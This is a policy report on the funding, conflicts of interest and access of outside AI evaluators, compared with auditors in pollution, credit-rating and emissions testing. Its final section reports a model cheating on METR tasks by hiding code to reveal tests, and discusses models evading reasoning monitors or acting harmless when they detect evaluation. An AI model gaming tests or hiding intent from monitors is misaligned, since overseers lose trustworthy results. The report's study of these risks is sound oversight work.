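METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. Shlegeris has pointed out that such comparisons can make developers less willing to share private information, so METR may have learned more by avoiding them. But a government or customer choosing between the four companies would probably have wanted to know which one was managing its risks worst.

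## How are outside evaluators organised and paid?

An evaluator that can pay its staff without money from AI companies is freer to displease them. METR relies mostly on donations. Apollo Research charges the companies whose models it tests. Accenture, which Anthropic hired as an evaluator in September 2026, also earns money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. Britain and the United States have their own taxpayer-funded institutes.

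| Evaluator | Legal form | Who pays | Who sets the questions | What else it sells or does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US nonprofit | Donors | Mostly METR, though its reviews start from a company's own risk report | Advises the European AI Office for a fee |
| Apollo Research | Began as a project under a charity | Clients, including developers it tests | Apollo and the client, by contract | Sells Watcher, a monitoring product |
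| Gray Swan | Start-up company | Investors and customers | The customer, or Gray Swan in its public contests | Sells tools that protect AI systems from attack |
| Accenture | Listed consultancy | Anthropic, for this work | Not yet settled | Sells consulting, including work with Claude |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Taxpayers | The institute, within ministers' priorities | Funds outside research, including METR's |
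| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of a federal agency | Taxpayers | The center, within the government's priorities | Writes guidance and works on standards |

### Evaluators that sell their services

Apollo Research began in 2023 under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that handled its legal and financial administration. Apollo thinks evaluators should charge for their work, at least until the field finds a better way to pay them. It says it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and that anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. The ban on grants makes sense because a company can renew a general grant because it found the evaluator agreeable, whereas a fee pays for a particular piece of work.

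Alarming research results could help Apollo sell its Watcher product, because businesses that worry about misbehaving AI agents are more likely to buy software that monitors them. Wanting to keep a developer as a client creates the opposite incentive. The two incentives won't necessarily cancel out, because Apollo could please both markets by reporting that a model is dangerous and that its developer is handling the danger well.

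Specialist security companies have similar mixed incentives. Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, runs contests in which people try to break AI models, and sells defences against such attacks. Zico Kolter, a co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its safety committee, which could make it awkward for Gray Swan to publish a harsh finding about OpenAI. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers, announced $80 million in venture capital in 2025. Its investors expect growth, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to sell to.

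An evaluator's funding sometimes comes from a competitor of the lab it evaluates. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns one of its evaluators and might prefer a harsh report to a mild one. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

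### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If they spread the money evenly, that is at least $400 million a year combined, about six times METR's record fundraising in 2026.

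Anthropic chose this evaluator and is paying it, a clear case of the auditee-pays model. The company acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). But no such fund existed, and Anthropic had just promised to bring in embedded evaluators.

Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% a year. The two companies had already formed their partnership in December 2025. According to Anthropic, they set up a joint business group, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and agreed to jointly fund a centre inside Accenture that designs new products with it. An Accenture evaluator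 who found a serious flaw in Claude would be criticising something that thousands of colleagues were recommending to clients.

A month after the Accenture announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators that hold no equity in the companies they evaluate and do not depend on them financially or operationally. This test seems too narrow, because a firm can have a strong interest in a partner's success without depending on that partner. Accenture, for example, can argue that it passes because it is far too big to depend on Anthropic.

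### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Neither needs to win contracts from developers, and their staff can handle classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a charity could not easily obtain.

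But ministers can change what these institutes study. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. When the British government replaced the word with "security" that February, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI and told it to assess AI systems from rival countries and to guard against foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome. A government that wants its own AI industry to win may be more comfortable with a damning report on a Chinese model than on an American one. Public money clearly brings its own pressures, though this doesn't show that either institute has softened a finding.

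Public institutes have also relied on voluntary agreements to see unreleased models, so they share some of the charities' worries about losing access.

### METR's donors

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was around $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

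METR's funding then grew quickly. In November 2025 it said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring), or $15 million in all. By August 2026, according to its *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is nearly five times what METR had said it could use, though commitments may cover several years, so the total isn't necessarily its annual budget. A charity with that much money promised can more easily survive a dispute with one developer.

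METR's donors are fairly varied. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those run by Longview Philanthropy. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute, itself an outside evaluator. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Because that office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, METR has at least one paying client with no incentive to make developers look good.

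METR has also tightened its rules on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In 2025 it was still open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. It now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. The old limit was lenient, since a charity that gets 40% of its income from one company's staff would find it hard to publish something that halved the value of their shares. The change could also cost METR a lot of money, because Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its employees large sums to give away, much of it to causes close to METR's.

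Wealthy donors often give through funds that pass the money on. The words "at their direction" mean that an employee can't avoid METR's rule by telling such a fund to donate to METR. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR themselves.

An evaluator's funders may also have invested in AI labs. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Tallinn has spent years warning about the dangers of AI and presumably wants METR to find real problems. But he could also gain or lose a great deal from Anthropic's share price, which is relevant to METR's financial independence.

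Critics of METR also object to its free access to companies' models. The companies normally charge by the token, a small chunk of text, but give METR tokens for free. This is reasonable for a single test, just as a restaurant inspector isn't expected to pay for the food, but it is harder to defend for METR's other research. Publishing the market value of the tokens from each company would let readers see how large the subsidy is.

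### Competing with AI companies for staff

METR reviews safety arguments that increasingly depend on how a company trained a particular model. The people who can follow those arguments could usually get a job at the company that wrote them, so METR competes with the labs for researchers. Because pay at the labs has risen, METR's fundraising now limits how fast it can hire.

Outside evaluators would struggle to match the wealth of lab employees. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees. If it split the whole $71 million equally among them, each would get about $2 million, or roughly a twentieth of what the average Anthropic employee was worth after the listing. Governments would struggle even more. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier lab.

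An evaluator could hire people who have already made their money at a lab, but they often still hold shares in it, which can be hard to sell. Barnes, METR's co-founder, wanted to get rid of OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict with METR's work, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally. It did not let Barnes donate the shares, put them into a charitable fund or give them to another employee. People leaving a listed company should find it easier to sell, since they can use the open market after any waiting period.

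Evaluators can sell their shares in a lab more easily than they can give up their ties to former colleagues there. Bak-Coleman notes that Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR, is credited for work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's conflict checklist didn't mention his earlier job because it covered only evaluators' employment at the time. Cunningham's familiarity with OpenAI may well have made him an unusually good judge of what the company said, but it is also why readers should have known about the job.

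Evaluators also move to labs. One of the evaluators on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's disclosures. This is a more direct conflict of interest than a past job at the lab being evaluated. METR could have moved that person to another project. But so few people are qualified that a strict rule requiring reassignment might leave nobody who understands the subject, and it would encourage staff to keep quiet about job talks until they had an offer.

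The same names recur across the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that drew up the AEF-1 standard. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Those ties had become a political problem by September, when *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had come under attack for them.

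### How Epoch AI failed to disclose OpenAI's funding

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, published a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of new and very hard problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%.

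Epoch updated its paper that day to say that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Few people noticed until January 2025, when an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six major contributors had not known about this arrangement, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had.

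Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors, but not systematically, that a lab was providing money, and had not named the lab. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see all the solutions except those to 50 problems.

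Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% on Epoch's test. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let the earlier model compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

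Access to the problems could have helped OpenAI even if it kept its promise not to train on them. It could have tested several versions of the model and announced only the luckiest score, the same risk as in Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena. Most readers of the 25% figure in December did not know about the access, so they could not allow for this risk.

Epoch's nonprofit status did not prevent any of this. The trouble came from a contract that let the funder decide when anyone could mention the funding. Epoch could have refused those terms, but it might then have had no money for the problems.

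Epoch did change its practice. For a harder set of problems that it added in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI could see 28 and that it had held back another 20 to check for an unfair advantage. In Epoch's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 hidden problems and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, the reverse of what cheating would produce.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such a list would not necessarily have revealed the FrontierMath deal, because OpenAI was paying for a commissioned product rather than making a donation. To avoid a repeat, an evaluator needs to disclose contracts as well as donations before anyone relies on the results.

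### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave METR as an example and compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In response, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not do that job because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, which could remove it at any time.

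Gyges's main argument is a comparison between METR's staff and financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have to step aside, and the accountant's managers should not have that kind of history with the company's managers either. Under such rules, Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether.

American regulators take personal ties between auditors and their clients seriously. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges over two partners who had grown too close to clients, one through a romance and the other through a friendship. So the comparison with auditors is fair, at least for the individuals concerned. Whether such ties would disqualify METR as a whole depends on who has which ties and what work they do, which is hard to tell from outside.

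The evidence for social ties comes largely from METR, which disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also said that it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. The disclosure is also vague, because "some METR staff" could mean two people in operations or the lead author of the report.

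The financial part of the case is less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have also invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation once funded ARC, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects the foundation always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

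If that $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total. METR could lose it and keep operating, so the grant is weak evidence that Anthropic's investors control METR. It does show how hard it is for an evaluator to find money with no connection to an AI company. The personal ties seem the more serious problem, because METR could find another donor more easily than its staff could distance themselves from friends.

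Gyges is also right about scale, but exaggerates in doubting whether METR has enough relevant staff for a poker game, since METR's website names 25 technical staff. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and METR examines several other companies too. A team of METR's size can review a risk report or investigate an incident, but it can't watch everything that happens inside Anthropic.

Some of the criticism should be directed at Amodei rather than METR. METR had already said in 2024, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it was not claiming to have audited anyone. Gyges thinks METR should also have corrected the comparison with bank supervisors. That seems reasonable, because METR benefits from the access that came with Amodei's promise, and readers might therefore expect it to say plainly which powers of a bank supervisor it lacks.

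METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any others in its reports. Apollo has a stricter rule for people with a financial interest, who must stay out of the evaluation. Under METR's policy, someone with a conflict can sometimes keep working on a report if readers are told about it, as the evaluator in job talks with Anthropic did. Disclosure helps readers who have other evidence to compare with the report. It helps much less when METR is the only outsider who has seen the material, because readers know a bias is possible but can't correct for it.

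Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be cheap for an organisation with $71 million in new commitments, and the firm could examine each person's ties without publishing private details. It could also report how many of the people who assess Anthropic would have to step aside under the rules accountants follow.

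## What do other industries show about who pays the auditor?

Accountants work under strict rules about friendships with clients, but the companies they audit still choose and pay them. Bond issuers also choose and pay their rating agencies, as factories do their pollution auditors and drivers do the garages that test their exhausts. All these auditors are outsiders rather than employees of the organisation or person they check. In a few of these industries, researchers have compared the auditors' verdicts with the truth or seen what happened when the payer changed. The strongest evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

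### How Gujarat's pollution audits worked

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court then ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

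The court tried to keep auditors from getting too close to the plants they audited. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not work well. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could shop around for a firm that would give it a good report at a low price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors were presumably reporting some measurements they had not taken.

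### The experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

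The new rules assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

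To find out how often auditors misreported under the old rules, the researchers sent the same colleges to some of those plants near the end of the second year. The auditors there had not been told to expect any checks. For particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and placed 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

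If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, readings would also cluster below the limit, but the colleges would have found the same cluster. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring would misreport those plants too.

### Effects on reports and pollution

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the suspicious band, while the colleges found 14% there.

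Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms signing up for the experiment. This is probably the most useful result for thinking about AI evaluators, because it suggests that an auditor's honesty depends partly on the terms of the job.

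About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

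The fall in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the board's penalties help to explain why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. The average fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap a few extreme readings. They argue that these readings are genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also very high.

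The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Paying for accuracy may have helped, because the pollution reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonuses began. But all the auditors under those rules became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

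Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors who got higher pay without any checks could go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some repeat checks. An auditor assigned at random would still skimp on the audit if the fee did not cover its cost.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's consent, and the new system began only in January 2015. It included random assignment and set fees. According to 3ie, as of 2019 the board had still not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, and officials read through the audit reports instead. This is a serious gap because officials can't tell from a report whether a figure just under the limit is real or invented. 3ie helped fund the research and presents it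 as a success, so its account of what Gujarat left out is fairly credible.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme and kept their old rules. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave the amount of the fee, and how the auditor receives it, to later guidelines.

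Gujarat's officials had evidence from their own plants but still delayed the part of the reforms that could most directly expose false readings. AI companies that adopt similar reforms might also start with the parts least likely to embarrass anyone.

### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

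*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. The higher ratings cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

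The rise was limited to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods is therefore unlikely to explain it. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that, over the same period, the agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and at predicting them earlier. This may be because a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information.

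The two findings are compatible, since an agency could favor its most valuable clients and still learn more about borrowers in general. More recent evidence also gives little support to the idea that issuer-paid ratings are generally worse. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Because the comparison includes only one investor-paid agency, the effect of who pays is hard to separate from the quality of that firm. Investors who already hold a bond may also have reasons to dislike a downgrade.

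Pressure to win business can also differ within a single agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of ratings for collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. One agency's surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. Both teams worked for the agency, so separating evaluators from sales may help even if they remain in-house. An AI developer could get some of this benefit by keeping its testers separate from the people responsible for a launch.

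### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions, and sets the price, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Since testers couldn't compete on price, one way to attract customers was to pass cars that should have failed.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. The garage stood to lose much more than the test fee, since service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost an estimated $2,200 a year.

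Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers allowed for the cars' model, age and mileage.

This was not an experiment, and garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. To test this, the researchers looked at 442 facilities that appeared to test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police forces, universities and electricity companies. These facilities did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, which suggests that competition for customers explains the pattern at other garages.

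These 442 facilities are also a rare example of in-house testers working alongside outsiders. With no competitors nearby, their pass rate was about four percentage points lower than that of the facilities open to the public, after the same adjustments. This may be because police cars and repair vans get harder use. But an organisation that maintains its own fleet also has a practical reason to find faults, much as an AI company wants to know about flaws that its staff can fix.

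In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of its testers, at least one per facility. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, competition was associated with leniency, and new facilities were especially likely to be lenient when they had rivals nearby. The state had fixed the fee, but customers could choose the tester, so testers still had a reason to please them.

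AI developers also choose among evaluators. Accenture's consulting business with Anthropic's models may be worth more than the test, just as the garage's repair business may be. Brundage and colleagues want many more organisations to be able to audit AI companies, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. New York's experience suggests that the contract terms should come before the new evaluators, or at least at the same time, because new evaluators might otherwise try to win clients by being easy on them.

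### What carries over to AI

These cases show that outsiders can be unreliable when the people they examine choose and pay them, but not how unreliable AI evaluators are. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently made up their readings, and there is no comparable evidence against METR or Apollo Research. The likelier problems in AI are tests that are too short, questions that nobody asks and findings worded too mildly. A reform that cut false pollution readings by 80% might do much less to fix these problems.

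Gujarat's auditors also had a simple question to answer. The rules set limits for named pollutants, and the auditors and the colleges measured them in the same way. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit schemes in fields including finance, health and transport, found that nearly all had specific standards, and warned that AI audits might lack them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent.

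Without an agreed standard, even an independent tester can miss the main problem. Raji and colleagues give the example of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tests face-recognition software. For years it did not measure whether error rates differed between demographic groups, so it missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Changing who paid for the tests would not have fixed this omission.

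Repeat checks are the Gujarat reform that AI companies could copy most easily, at least for narrow tests. A model is in one way easier to recheck than a factory, whose emissions change daily. A company can keep the exact version the first evaluator tested, and a second evaluator can rerun the tasks on it with the same scaffolding. Such a check would expose careless scoring and selective reporting. It would not show whether the tasks were the right ones, and two honest experts could still disagree about a company's overall risk.

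Paying for accuracy is not yet practical for most AI evaluations, because nobody has a true answer to compare them with. If an evaluator earned a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, both would have a reason to give the conventional answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A government institute could try this by training a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and asking evaluators to find it. That would be a fair test of the evaluators' skill, but would reveal less about their willingness to report a real flaw that embarrassed a client.

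AI companies could start paying evaluators fixed fees from a common pool now, since they are few and have plenty of money. But the New York garages show that a fixed fee does little while customers still choose their testers. A pool would also do little for METR, which depends on the companies for access rather than fees.

Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and they offered to do more audits than the new rules required. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and many of them have ties to a developer. If six organisations could assess a company's safeguards but four had conflicts of interest, the evaluator would be drawn from the remaining two, and the company could get to know both quite well.

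Assigning evaluators at random could work sooner for a well-defined task that several organisations can already do, such as measuring a model's hacking ability. It makes less sense for embedded evaluators, who may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields such as finance, where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A longer assignment would give an embedded evaluator time to become useful, but also time to form friendships with the company's staff, which could weaken the evaluator's independence.

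Somebody would also need the power to make a company accept the evaluator it drew. A court order backed Gujarat's audits, and a plant that failed to file one risked closure. Even so, about three in ten plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, though some of them had closed or did not think the rules applied to them. An AI company that lets evaluators in voluntarily could decline to take part if it disliked the evaluator it drew.

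A more accurate report would not necessarily make a model safer, either. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution when the regulator, which could cut off their electricity, was getting more accurate reports. An outside evaluator has no such power over an AI company, so its findings will change the company's behaviour only if managers, customers or a government act on them.

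## How much can outside evaluators see?

An outside evaluator of an unreleased AI model can examine only what the company allows, unlike a pollution auditor in Gujarat, who could put a probe in a factory's chimney. The evaluator may get only a chat window, or may work alongside the company's own researchers. Deeper access lets an evaluator answer harder questions, though even people inside the company can't answer some of them.

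### Testing the model

The shallowest form of access is use of the public product. If a tester gets a public chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, other users could do it too, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they couldn't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage caps may leave too few results for reliable statistics. The model is also already on sale, so the findings come too late to affect its release.

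A company can instead give evaluators a version of the model that has its safety filters off and rarely refuses requests. Evaluators can use this version to estimate the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities, and compare it with the product to estimate how much the safeguards help. For a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version alongside the final one. As in the 2023 tests, the result depends on the scaffolding. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. OpenAI also sent METR a guide to setting up the software that runs its coding agent.

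Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies often hide the raw text from customers but may let an evaluator read it. Reading it helps the evaluator tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, refusing, or holding back, and can also expose cheating.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on detecting cheating. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by hiding code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

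The written reasoning may also mislead. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If later models seem better behaved, they may have improved or may have learned to evade the monitoring, and METR thinks a conventional pre-release test cannot show which. Future models may not write reasoning that people can read. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards such models.

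The deepest access to the model itself covers its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Charnock and colleagues call full access of this kind "white-box", and it includes being able to fine-tune the model. "Grey-box" access gives the evaluator only some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Those probabilities can save a lot of testing. If a model would pick a dangerous option on a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 tries, the probabilities could reveal that rate in one run, while a tester who sees only the model's answers would need tens of thousands of runs to measure it.

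Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can test what someone who stole the weights could train it to do, which ARC could not check in 2023. Access to activations may help when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release. Even if the model never writes that it has recognised the test, its activations might show signs that it has. Researchers cannot yet read activations well enough to certify that a model has no hidden aim, so finding no sign of one is only weak evidence that none exists.

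### Records and people

Training records include the data a model learned from, the behaviour that training rewarded, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. An evaluator can use them to investigate when and why a model began to misbehave, and to check claims that a tester of the finished model has to take on trust. For example, METR was reassured that OpenAI avoids penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because such penalties might teach the model to hide its intentions. An evaluator with the training records could check whether OpenAI avoids this.

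The records of a large training run are too long for a visiting team to read in full, so the team has to know where to look. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But it argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developer, and use that expertise at several companies. This would work only if outside reviews of training runs became routine.

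From staff interviews and internal messages, an evaluator can learn whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model, who received a warning, and why a launch went ahead. But employees who fear for their jobs may say little, and the frankest conversations may leave no written record.

Even very deep access may not settle a question. METR saw a lot of confidential evidence for its October 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

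### Access Levels and AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three Access Levels. At AL1, evaluators can prompt the model and read its outputs ("black-box" access), and they get minimal information about how the company built it. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result.

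The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. On this reading, a company could claim best practice while showing evaluators very little.

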